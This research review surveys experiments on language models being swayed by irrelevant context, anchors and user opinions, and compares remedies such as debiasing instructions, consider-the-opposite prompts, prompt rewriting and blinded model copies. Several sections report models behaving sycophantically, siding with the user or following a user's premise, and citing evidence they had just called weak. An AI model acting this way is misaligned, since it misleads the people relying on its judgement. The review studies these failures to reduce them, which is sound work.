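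In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave models 24 everyday choices at work, such as whether to ask for a second proofread or publish after one. Before each choice, the model read a report about successes or failures at other organisations. The reports were irrelevant to the choice but had large effects on it. Reports of failures made GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, choose the riskier option 50 percentage points less often.

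Zheng and colleagues then added the instruction "When using external information, evaluate it critically." They tested it only on five open-weight models, where the effects were smaller to begin with. Reports of failures lowered the rate of less cautious choices by 14 points without the instruction and by 9 points with it. The effect was about 37 percent smaller, but the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The instruction didn't weaken the effect of reports of success.

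The instruction reduced the effect of the reports mainly by making models more cautious when they had no report to read. Without the instruction, models made the less cautious choice 43 percent of the time with no report and 29 percent of the time after reading reports of failures. With the instruction, the figures were 34 and 25 percent. Models given both a report and the instruction therefore ended up further from the original 43 percent than models given only a report. These choices had no correct answer, so the added caution may have been an improvement, but it is different from ignoring the report.

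A gentler test used opinions from Reddit on questions such as whether to buy or rent a home. Swapping an opinion for its opposite changed the models' probability of choosing to buy by 55.5 percentage points, or by 46.5 points when the prompt also told them to "remain objective". Across three topics, the instruction reduced the opinions' influence by 15 to 20 percent.

Zheng and colleagues also read 48 pieces of reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote before making the workplace choices. All 48 used the report to support the recommendation, and 25 did so after admitting that it was limited evidence. In the proofreading case, the model noted that the report suggested a correlation and didn't set a rule, then used it to justify publishing after one proofread. The researchers didn't choose these examples at random, and written reasoning may not show what caused the answer. But if a model can say that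 a passage is weak evidence and still rely on it, then it lacks more than the knowledge that the prompt contains irrelevant information.

### Instructions against cues

Telling a model to ignore the user's opinion works much better on some models than on others, even though an opinion is easier to spot than a slanted report. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) attached remarks such as "It is probably not the case" to yes-or-no questions and told the models: "Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer." Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best, but the remark still had some influence on them. Some other models became more sycophantic with the instruction than without it.

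The most favourable recent evidence for prompting comes from *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which compares four changes to the prompt. The best single change lowered the rate of sycophancy by 23 to 28 percentage points for a Llama model, 27 to 34 for a Qwen model and 16 to 18 for a GPT model. These effects are much larger than those Shi and colleagues found. Prompting without any training brought the more capable models close to the best achievable result. However, the four changes included step-by-step reasoning as well as a simple instruction, which may have been too weak for Llama. The results therefore support changing the prompt more clearly than they support telling the model to ignore the user.

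An instruction can fail even when it names the exact problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models grade texts by choosing from a list of scores, and found that the order of the list affected the grades. Telling the models to ignore the order barely changed this bias, which stayed at 0.99 times its original size. Giving them two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it to 0.66 times. In the arithmetic experiment, a demonstration and an instruction did about equally well, but here only the demonstration helped much.

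### Telling the model what to use

"Ignore what is irrelevant" leaves the model to work out what is relevant. A developer can instead have it state the relevant considerations first.

*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) tested six small or inexpensive models on pairs of software dilemmas with the same logic. One version in each pair contained biasing words, such as a remark that an option had worked before. Without any added instructions, the models gave different answers to the two versions 12.9 percent of the time. A warning not to let any cognitive bias influence their reasoning lowered this to 10.3 percent. Adding that the model was an unbiased software engineer lowered it to 8.3 percent, but this improvement was significant only when the researchers pooled all the biases and models. Asking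 for step-by-step reasoning raised the rate to 16.1 percent.

They then told the models to first describe the software engineering practices relevant to the dilemma, and then use them to justify the decision. Together with the warning, this roughly halved the rate, to 6.3 percent. It didn't help when the dilemma revealed how a decision had turned out, and could make matters worse, perhaps because the models picked practices that fitted the known outcome. On the most complex dilemmas, the rate was still 12.2 percent.

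*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) provides similar evidence. When a model plays a person with a given attitude to risk, that attitude can also affect its answers to questions unrelated to risk. An instruction that specified what the attitude applied to, and what to do by default elsewhere, limited this effect better than one that only forbade it. Labelling each question as not being about risk worked in only 4 of 31 cases.

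But stating what matters is not enough by itself. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the model had to pick the cheapest product that met every listed requirement. One shopper needed a charger of at least 65 watts. Charger A met all the requirements and cost 49 Australian dollars, while charger B cost 44 but supplied only 60 watts. The prompt said that the listed specifications were authoritative, so the model had enough information to dismiss a review of B's packaging. Across 24 such tasks, irrelevant reviews still raised the probability of the wrong choice from 9.1 to 19.9 percent. Criticism of the wrong product increased this probability almost as much as praise did.

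The models in that experiment had to answer with a single letter, whereas those in the software experiment wrote out the relevant practices before deciding. Criteria may help more when the model has to apply them in writing, which could explain the difference. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B reasoned at length about the choices at work and was still swayed.

### Debiasing prompts that target other problems

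Research on debiasing prompts often covers several biases at once, and many of them don't involve irrelevant context. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, sorted biases into four families and tested prompts against them on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B:

| Family | Example | Change in score with debiasing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Response | choosing the option listed first | +40.5 |
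| Social | falling back on a stereotype when the facts are unclear | +5.9 |
| Information processing | preferring a product because of the order of the descriptions | about −1 |
| Judgement | anchoring, sunk costs | −4.4 |

The judgement family is the closest to irrelevant context, and the prompts made it worse. But it also includes neglect of base rates and attachment to the status quo, so the average doesn't show the effect on anchoring alone. The large gain for option order seems to conflict with the finding that an instruction did nothing for the order of scores. This may be partly because *CogBias* defines the change as the score with a neutral prompt minus the score with a biased one. If the biased prompt encouraged the model to favour the first option, some of the 40.5 points came from removing that encouragement, and adding an instruction to an ordinary prompt would help less.

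*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) used 16 questions from psychology, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. One preference question gives the model $1,000 and offers a choice between $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. Another gives it $2,000 and offers a choice between losing $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both, but most people take the sure $500 in the first and gamble in the second. Neither question contains irrelevant information for the model to ignore. Only one of the 16 questions, a belief question, concerns anchoring.

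Researchers told 12 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to think of themselves as a rational investor who maximises expected utility. This one-sentence instruction increased rational answers by 4.3 percent on questions about preferences and 3.3 percent on questions about beliefs. More detailed guidance did no better. On three questions about risk, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility didn't reduce the biases. Adding a summary of the mistakes people make, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced rational answers by about 29 percent.

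Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. The long description of how people choose may also have made the models more likely to choose that way, even though the prompt called those choices mistakes. Either way, the result is a reason to keep a debiasing instruction short. It is weak evidence about distractors, though, because the tests used older models and questions about risk.

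### Where to put the instruction

Developers can put an instruction in the system prompt, which sets general rules for a conversation, or in the user's message, next to the question. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared both positions, using an instruction that told models to decide according to values. They reworded moral, medical and legal dilemmas without changing the facts, for example by stressing short-term or long-term consequences, and counted how often the rewording changed a model's decision.

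| Model | No instruction | Before the question | After the question | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 20.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.9% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 26.9% | 29.3% | 22.0% |

The system prompt was the best position for all three models, although it made almost no difference to Mistral. These are small models, and the experiment tests the wording of relevant facts, so the result may not carry over to distractors. Rewording the instruction also had a much larger effect than moving it. When Hwang and colleagues told the models to evaluate the situation objectively, between 51 and 53 percent of decisions changed. With two options, about that many would change if a model's answers to the two versions were unrelated.

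Zheng and colleagues, whose experiment did involve irrelevant context, found the opposite pattern. Reports of failures had an effect of 14.1 points without the instruction to evaluate information critically, 10.9 points with it in the system prompt or its equivalent, and 6.8 points with it in the user's message. But even when there was no report, the instruction lowered the rate of less cautious choices by 12.3 points in the user's message, compared with 4.6 points in the system prompt. The apparent advantage of putting it in the user's message may therefore be mostly a general push towards caution.

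The best place to put the instruction probably depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models up to 160 rules to follow in an essay, which tests obedience to instructions more than resistance to distraction. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message improved compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and reduced it by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. A developer relying on an instruction needs to test it in both places on the model they will use, including on prompts without irrelevant information, to see whether it changes those answers too.

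## The case for making the model argue against what it was given

An instruction to ignore a number adds no information about the right answer. A model that has just judged whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords still has that number in its prompt, along with whatever facts the number brought up. Asking the model to consider the opposite is meant to supply what is missing, which could be reasons why 2,500 is too high or just a second, lower anchor. Once the model writes a reason against the original anchor, that reason becomes part of its context and can influence its estimate.

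Making a model argue against what it was given is an attractive idea because considering reasons against an anchor removed about two-thirds of its influence in people, while warnings removed much less. The evidence from models is more limited, and much of it tests something slightly different.

### "Could you be wrong?"

*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) takes the argument directly from research on people. A model's training text is full of counter-arguments, failed replications and descriptions of common biases, but an ordinary prompt tends to bring out only the most familiar answer. Hills therefore suggests asking "Could you be wrong?" after the model answers, and demonstrates this with three ChatGPT-4o conversations.

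In one, he asked ChatGPT to assign the name Sara or John to each of 14 words. It gave all seven words about home and family to Sara and all seven about work to John. After the follow-up question, it said it had followed gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. In another, ChatGPT answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of an organ that doesn't exist, even though one option was "I don't know or cannot answer". When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it noted that the disorder seemed to be fictional.

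The last conversation was about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people choose less readily, or are less satisfied, when they have more options. ChatGPT described the effect without mentioning that a meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of almost zero. It mentioned the failed replications only in response to the follow-up question.

Hills ran each conversation more than ten times with consistent results, and got similar results from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. But these are demonstrations, not controlled trials. He didn't score the answers or try a neutral follow-up such as "Tell me more", which might also have brought out the failed replications. None of the conversations involved an anchor. All three first answers had a known flaw, so the conversations can't show how often the question makes a model doubt a correct answer.

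Hills also recommends repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. He tried this on a moral dilemma that reveals omission bias, the preference for harm through inaction over harm through action. ChatGPT named more familiar biases first, then named omission bias along with many others after repeated questions. Someone who knows what is wrong can pick the right criticism from such a list, but a user who doesn't is left with many candidates.

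The timing may also be a problem, since the question comes after the model has answered. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep a first answer it could see, even when it received opposing advice. This tendency was just as strong when the researchers had replaced the first answer with a wrong one. This is a reason to ask for counter-arguments before the model gives an estimate.

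### Remedies on forecasting questions

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared several remedies, including the two-anchor method, on actual anchors. Their results are dated because they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The experiment used 62 questions from a forecasting game called Play the Future. One asks for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on Sunday. Its background fact is that it was 68°F at the same time last Sunday. In the control condition, the model saw only this fact. In the other two conditions, it also saw a low hint (Tom from the game predicts 60°F) or a high one (Sally predicts 76°F). Each model answered 30 times per condition.

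Twelve of the questions used other players' predictions as hints, and these moved the answers of all three models in the expected direction every time. Lou and Sun tried their remedies on these 12 questions only, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought), for the principles behind the answer, or for reflection, in which the model reviews and corrects its reasoning. They also told the models to ignore the prediction. Dividing the differences they report by the gap between the hints, and averaging over the 12 questions, gives these anchoring indices:

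| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Chain of thought | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Instruction to ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflection | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the remedies made a real difference, and most of the indices went up slightly. The test of the instruction to ignore the prediction was not entirely fair, because the prompt also told the model to base its guess on "the provided information", which included the prediction.

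Lou and Sun then showed GPT-4 both hints at once. On one question, its average answer was 10.00 with only the background fact, 13.52 with the high hint, 8.73 with the low hint and 10.07 with both. On eight of the 12 questions, its answer with both hints was close to its answer with neither. The comparison slightly overstates how well the two-anchor method works, because the answers with one hint come from the chain-of-thought prompt. On this question, the high and low answers were 4.79 apart with chain of thought and 2.03 without it.

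### Why two anchors can cancel out

Lou and Sun suggest that hints from several angles stop the model from fixing on any one of them. However, their figures fit a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-4 took something like an average. The table shows two questions on which the method worked and two on which it failed:

| Neither hint | Low hint | High hint | Midpoint of the two | Both hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
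| 10.00 | 8.73 | 13.52 | 11.13 | 10.07 |
| 68.00 | 60.90 | 75.73 | 68.32 | 68.53 |
| 234,700 | 381,525 | 522,600 | 452,063 | 453,543 |
| 6.00 | 9.00 | 11.70 | 10.35 | 10.00 |

In the last two rows, even the low hint raised GPT-4's answer. With both hints, its answer was near the midpoint and far above its original answer, in one case almost double. The same thing happened on the other two questions where the method failed.

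A second anchor therefore helps when it lies on the other side of the model's original answer and shifts the answer about as much as the first does. A developer who can choose such an anchor already knows roughly what the model would have said without one, and could use that answer instead. A wrong guess will shift the model towards a wrong answer. Counter-reasons might avoid this problem, because the model can produce them without anyone choosing a number, but Lou and Sun didn't ask the model for any.

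It is also unclear whether the original answer was good. Lou and Sun treat it as free of bias, although the model had already seen the background fact. On 44 of the 54 questions with a relevant background fact, GPT-4 gave nearly the same answer in all 30 runs. The second row of the table appears to be the Ottawa question, where GPT-4 repeated last Sunday's 68°F. Adding two balanced predictions may only have made it copy last week's temperature again. Lou and Sun compared the answers only with one another, not with actual outcomes, so their results don't show that two anchors improved the forecasts.

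Many of the hints were also informative. For a question about Tesla's share price, the background fact was last Tuesday's price at 1 pm, $334.34, and the hints were that day's low of $326.00 and high of $343.55. A forecaster who learns of the $326 low has some reason to lower the estimate. Another player's prediction is also evidence if that player knows anything about the subject. An index of 0.88 seems too high for a prediction by an unknown Tom or Sally, but the ideal index isn't necessarily 0. It would have helped to attribute the same number once to a random generator and once to a reliable source, as Jhang did, to separate reasonable updating from bias.

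### Asking for independent criteria

Huang and colleagues tested remedies on more clearly defined anchors. Their dataset, SynAnchors, contains the questions about fjords and pelicans. The model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and people then filtered them and looked up the true values. They preferred facts that models were unlikely to have memorised, such as how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (15 cm).

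SynAnchors has 60 comparison questions like the one about fjords, with anchors between about half and twice the true value, and 40 questions that include an unrelated number, such as 514 notifications on a phone. A comparison question counts as anchored if the high and low anchors lead to significantly different answers and the index is above 0.4. A question with an unrelated number counts as anchored if the number changes the answers significantly and by more than 20 percent on average. By these rules, 22 to 61 percent of questions were anchored, depending on which of 11 models answered.

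Huang and colleagues tried their remedies on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their own prompt, Anti-DP, asks the model to "identify your independent criteria" and consider how it would judge the quantity without a reference value. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, then answers again. These are the percentages of questions that counted as anchored:

| Prompt | Llama, comparison | Llama, unrelated number | Qwen, comparison | Qwen, unrelated number |
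|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Background fact added | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Anti-DP | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |

Across both types of question, Anti-DP lowered Llama's share of anchored questions from 34.7 to 24.7 percent, while Qwen's went from 40.0 to 40.8 percent. Huang and colleagues report the Llama result as an improvement of "up to 10%", meaning percentage points. They also tried fine-tuning and a different method of choosing the output words, which moved the overall shares by less than four points. They conclude that none of the remedies removes the anchoring effect.

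The results for comparison questions still give some support to the idea that the model needs new material to work with. Both "rethink the answer" and Anti-DP gave the model a second attempt, but only Anti-DP told it what to think about. Qwen became more anchored when it rethought its answer and less anchored when it looked for independent criteria. But Anti-DP also gave the model room to reason before its new answer, which may account for some of the difference. The average index fell by about a quarter in both models, well short of the two-thirds drop that counter-reasons produced in people.

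Anti-DP increased anchoring in both models when the numbers were unrelated to the question, the clearest cases of irrelevant context in the dataset. Warning a model about reference values may draw its attention to a number, such as one from a slot machine, that it would otherwise have ignored. But the other prompts also increased anchoring on these questions, so adding text of any kind may have this effect. The background facts could even act as new anchors. In Huang and colleagues' example about plastic waste, one of these facts is that the UK has 27.8 million households.

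Anti-DP resembles the method of Sovrano and colleagues, who had models state the relevant software practices before deciding. On dilemmas that contained an anchor, the rate of changed decisions fell to about 3.5 percent with this method, but the decrease was not statistically significant after correction.

### Letting the model rewrite its own prompt

A model can also revise the question instead of the answer. *Cognitive Bias in High-Stakes Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called BiasBuster, in which models decide which students to admit to a college programme. In the paper's "self-help" method, the model first rewrites the prompt so that it wouldn't bias a reviewer, then answers the new version.

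Rewriting nearly eliminated the effect of question wording on GPT-4. GPT-4 admitted 37.5 percent of applicants when asked whether to admit them and 78.0 percent when asked whether to reject them. After rewriting, the figures were 27.0 and 28.0 percent, so the gap fell from 40.5 points to 1. A warning to be mindful of cognitive bias instead widened the gap to 47 points. For GPT-3.5, though, the warning cut the gap from 16.5 points to 3.5, while rewriting left a gap of 8 points in the opposite direction. The two Llama models admitted almost nobody to begin with, so their gaps mean little.

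Rewriting often works by deleting the irrelevant context, though it looks like self-criticism. In one example, the original prompt says that the reader has previously worked with Student A, and the rewritten prompt leaves this out. The model doesn't have to argue against the sentence because it is no longer in the prompt when the model answers. GPT-4's success is therefore better evidence for blinding than for consider-the-opposite.

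In the anchoring test, the anchors were the model's own decisions about earlier applicants, so Echterhoff and colleagues couldn't have the model delete or rewrite them. Instead, they showed it the full list of students and decisions and asked it to change any that might be biased. GPT-4 changed 17.5 percent of its decisions and Llama-2-13B changed 52.1 percent.

To test whether reviewing decisions helped, the researchers presented the same students in different orders and measured how far each student's admission rate was from the model's overall rate. A higher score, on a scale from 0 to 1, suggests that decisions depended more on the student and less on the order. GPT-4's score rose from 0.250 to 0.283, GPT-3.5's stayed at 0.362 and Llama-2-13B's fell from 0.200 to 0.120. Reviewing decisions that remained in view helped GPT-4 far less than rewriting the question had.

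Lyu et al. (2025), in *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making*, object that self-help handles one type of bias at a time, but a real prompt may contain several or none. Rewriting a harmless prompt is also risky, because small changes in wording can shift a model's decisions.

### The experiment that is missing

No one appears to have published a test of the human procedure on language models. Such a test would show a model an anchor, ask why that number might be too high or too low, and measure how closely the estimate still followed it. Existing experiments on anchors ask the model for other things, such as independent criteria, five estimates instead of one, or a restatement of the anchor. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tried the restatement and found a small, statistically uncertain benefit.

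Researchers have tried related methods on other biases. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) used one that psychologists call "consider-the-alternative", having ChatGPT accept or reject a set of gambles together instead of one at a time. With this method, the difference the study had found in ChatGPT's loss aversion appeared only when the possible gain and loss were equal.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) reports the closest controlled experiment. It uses a classic test of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule and has up to 45 turns to find it. On each turn it states its best guess, proposes three more numbers and is told whether they fit. A person who sees 2, 4, 6 and suspects "even numbers going up" will often test 8, 10, 12, which would also fit if the rule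 were just "numbers going up". Testing 1, 3, 5 would distinguish the two rules.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave models two prompts adapted from research on people. "Think in opposites" told the model to take a property of its last three numbers and propose three that were opposite in that respect. "Dual goal" had it look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. These are the average percentages of rules that the models discovered:

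| Models | No added strategy | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reason before answering | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| Five that answer directly | 19 | 25 | 13 |

Both prompts clearly helped the models that reason before answering, but results for the others were mixed. This is good evidence that a strategy meant for people can improve a model's search for evidence. It also suggests that a model needs to reason before answering to use the strategy, and short-answer tests of anchoring often don't allow that.

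But the game contains no irrelevant context, and it gives the model feedback that an estimation task doesn't. When the model proposes 1, 3, 5, it learns whether those numbers fit, so even a poorly chosen test can correct its guess. When a model lists reasons why Norway might have fewer than 2,500 fjords, it gets no feedback on which of them are true. The anchor has already influenced the model, so its reasons could be as one-sided as the estimate they are meant to correct.

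## The case for withholding the information

Warnings and counter-arguments are meant to recover the answer a model would give without the anchor, but they leave the anchor in the prompt, where it can still affect the answer. Supporters of withholding the anchor, or blinding, think that neither people nor models can disregard information just because someone asks them to, which fits the research on hindsight and jurors. With a model, though, a developer can get the unanchored answer directly by running a fresh copy and leaving the anchor out of the prompt.

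### Asking a model to forget race and gender

Christian and Mazor tested whether a model can work out what it would have said without a piece of information. They used 65 scenarios that called for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to award a scholarship, and "yes" was always the better answer for that person. Combining each scenario with two genders and four races gave 520 prompts. Within a scenario, these prompts differed only in gender, race and grammar. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and called the person "they". The model's answers to these are the blinded answers, and the distance from a blinded answer is the absolute difference in log-odds.

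The models were Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and open-weight, and GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model. Three instructions told them not to discriminate, told them to ignore race and gender, or asked what they would have decided without knowing either. In a fourth version, the conversation also contained a rewritten scenario without race and gender, and the prompt told the model to think only about that. These are the average distances from the blinded answers:

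| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewritten scenario added | 3.81 | 7.25 |

All four attempts moved the answers further from the blinded ones. A shift of 9.24 is enough to take a model from a 1 percent chance of answering "yes" to a 99 percent chance. The three instructions did mostly reduce the average gaps between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all of them.

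An instruction can shrink the gap between groups while moving the model's answers further from its blinded answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a blinded model gives a loan approval log-odds of 0, or a 50 percent chance. When the prompt mentions gender, the log-odds are 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so the gap is 1 and the average distance from the blinded answer is 0.5. If an instruction raises both log-odds to 3, the gap disappears but the average distance grows to 3, and both applicants have a 95 percent chance of approval. Something similar happened with Qwen, which favored "yes" much more strongly when it estimated its blinded answer than when the information was actually withheld.

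Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. On the scholarship question, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 without an instruction, and women by 1.95 when instructed to estimate its blinded answer. A lender who cares only about equal treatment of groups might still want such an instruction, but it could change who gets a loan in ways unrelated to fairness.

The distances may overstate the models' failure. The blinded prompts contained none of these instructions, so some of the change may come from the added wording rather than race and gender. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first.

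The rewritten scenario is the closest test of whether a model can disregard what it has read. Christian and Mazor wrote the new version themselves and presented it as the model's own work, so a poor rewrite can't explain the result. Race and gender no longer had a significant overall effect, but GPT-4.1 leaned too far towards "yes" and Qwen too far towards "no". Adding a clean version of the scenario didn't undo the effect of keeping the original in the conversation.

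### Letting the model consult a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. The models seldom used it, and almost never when told not to discriminate. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 24 percent. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, Qwen used it 8 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 35 percent.

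Many of the models' calls were also poor. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 33 percent of its calls after being told to ignore race and gender. Qwen did so in 78 percent. Sometimes a model sent the scenario without the question, even though the copy had no access to the rest of the conversation.

To find out what a good call would achieve, the researchers wrote the calls themselves. They showed each model a "yes" from its copy and, separately, a "no", and combined the results:

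P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after the copy's yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after the copy's no)

Suppose the copy answers yes 70 percent of the time, and the model answers yes 95 percent of the time after the copy answers yes and 10 percent after it answers no. Overall, the model answers yes 69.5 percent of the time (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10), almost the same rate as the copy.

Both models deferred to their copies in most cases. With each of the three instructions, access to the copy's answer brought the models' answers closer to the blinded answers than with no instruction, and no race or gender had a significant advantage. Part of this success is guaranteed, because a copy that isn't given race can't respond to it. The experiment also shows that the original model usually accepts the copy's answer, but a developer who doesn't need its agreement could use the copy's answer directly.

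### When a model overrules its copy

The other half of the study used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about cleaning up after meals. Every prompt contained both people's accounts and asked the model to choose a side. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Relabelling an account as the user's own raised the log-odds that the model would choose it by 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1.

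Instructions didn't fix this either. Qwen's figure stayed above 11 with every instruction. GPT-4.1's figure fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 with most of them, but telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the figure to −5.94, which means it sided against the user.

The blinded copy saw the same accounts with people labelled by random letters, such as Person D and Person Q. GPT-4.1 followed its copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. For Qwen the figures were 94 and 89 percent. These gaps show that some sycophancy remained, though much less than with instructions alone. Qwen's reported overall rate, 85 percent, is lower than both of its figures, so it can't be their average.

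Showing the models what they would otherwise have said did not remove the bias, so at least some of it has a cause other than not knowing that answer. Christian and Mazor call the remaining bias intentional, which is harder to establish. GPT-4.1 also overruled its copy 17 percent of the time when the copy agreed with the user, so only the 7-point difference suggests sycophancy. The words "my side" were also still in the prompt when the model made its final choice.

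Text can influence a model even when the model has been told it is wrong. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models an incorrect solution to a problem before asking them to solve it. On most tests, the models did substantially worse than without the solution, even when the prompt said it was incorrect. The same effect could lead a model to overrule a blinded copy, even without any intention to please the user.

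### Rewriting the prompt before answering

In an earlier form of blinding, described in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023), a model rewrites the prompt without its irrelevant parts, then answers from the new version alone. One problem asks how many pieces of candy Mary has if Megan has 5 and Mary has three times as many plus 10 more. It also mentions that Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B, a Meta model, included the books in its equation and answered 328. The rewritten problem left out Max, and the model correctly answered 25.

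They also used 200 trivia prompts in which the user suggested a right or wrong answer, or doubted the right one:

| Prompt | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| With the user's opinion | 62.8 |
| With the opinion and an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7 |
| Rewritten prompt, with the original kept | 74.5 |
| Rewritten prompt only | 80.3 |
| Without any opinion | 82.0 |

Rewriting the prompt recovered about nine-tenths of the lost accuracy, while the instruction alone recovered less than half. Keeping the original prompt alongside the rewritten one lowered accuracy by almost 6 points, which is consistent with Christian and Mazor's result with the rewritten scenario. On Shi and colleagues' arithmetic problems with on-topic distractors, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent.

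Rewriting the prompt can also remove more than it should. In another test, LLaMA commented on arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written. GPT-4 rated the neutrality of these comments at 3.82 out of 5 after rewriting, compared with 3.0 when the prompt had never contained the user's opinion. The rewrite had probably toned down the arguments as well. The extra neutrality may be welcome, but it means that rewriting did not reproduce the comments LLaMA would have made if it had never seen the user's opinion.

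### When the filter misses the distractor

Rewriting helps only if the model leaves out the right sentence. *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested this on medical exam questions. In one question, the correct answer was smudge cells, and the added sentence was about the patient's aunt's parrot, which had teardrop-shaped feathers. This led a Llama model to choose teardrop cells. In its written reasoning, the model called the parrot a red herring but then used it as a clue.

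The researchers had a separate model write several distractors for each wrong option and kept the one that misled it most, so this is a severe test. The instruction to ignore irrelevant conditions changed accuracy by no more than about half a point for the three models they tried it on. The results for System 2 Attention varied widely:

| Model | Rewrites that kept the distractor (%) | Accuracy with no distractor (%) | With distractor (%) | With distractor, after rewriting (%) |
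|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 10 | 70.9 | 50.7 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 | 61.7 | 40.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 63.4 | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99 | 42.4 | 19.9 | 21.0 |

When rewriting the prompt, Phi-4 usually removed the distractor and regained most of its accuracy. Qwen and OLMo nearly always copied the distractor into the new prompt, so rewriting hardly helped them. These are all fairly small models, and a stronger one might remove distractors more reliably.

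Removing a distracting sentence works well if it has been correctly identified. Hong and colleagues blocked four models' attention to a known distractor, so that later tokens could not draw on it. The models' average accuracy rose from 40.8 to 64.4 percent, close to their accuracy without a distractor.

One method blocks each sentence of a medical case in turn and picks the one whose removal most weakens the model's current answer, without asking the model what is irrelevant. That sentence could describe a vital symptom, so the method leaves it out only if the model's internal representation of it fits poorly with the rest of the case. Accuracy on questions with distractors rose by 16.7 to 22.8 points for three models, but accuracy on questions without them fell by 1.5 to 2.1 points. The method handles only multiple-choice questions and needs access to the model's internals.

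A filter also has to read the material, so it can itself be distracted. Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of cleaning up a wrong solution. In the first, the model revised the solution before using it. In the second, the model planned an approach without seeing the solution, then kept only the steps that seemed correct and useful. These are average accuracies for six models on fairly hard problems:

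| Problems | No solution shown (%) | Wrong solution (%) | After revising it (%) | After filtering it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.2 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 57.5 |
| Science | 54.8 | 33.1 | 36.0 | 54.4 |
| Predicting inputs to code | 69.1 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 60.9 |

On science questions, revising barely helped, while filtering restored nearly all the lost accuracy. This suggests that a filter works better when it starts from a plan made without seeing the wrong solution. But revising did slightly better than filtering on mathematics and code, so such a plan isn't always an advantage. Both methods at least double the computation needed for an answer.

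Filtering can also improve answers mainly because it shortens the prompt. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) examined long prompts containing many documents, including distractors that were hard to tell from useful documents. Removing some of these hard distractors improved the answers, but so did shortening the prompt while keeping their proportion the same, and almost all of the improvement came from the shorter prompt. Lee and colleagues also found that methods for managing the context did not make models robust to the distractors in their study.

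### Information that is relevant to only part of a task

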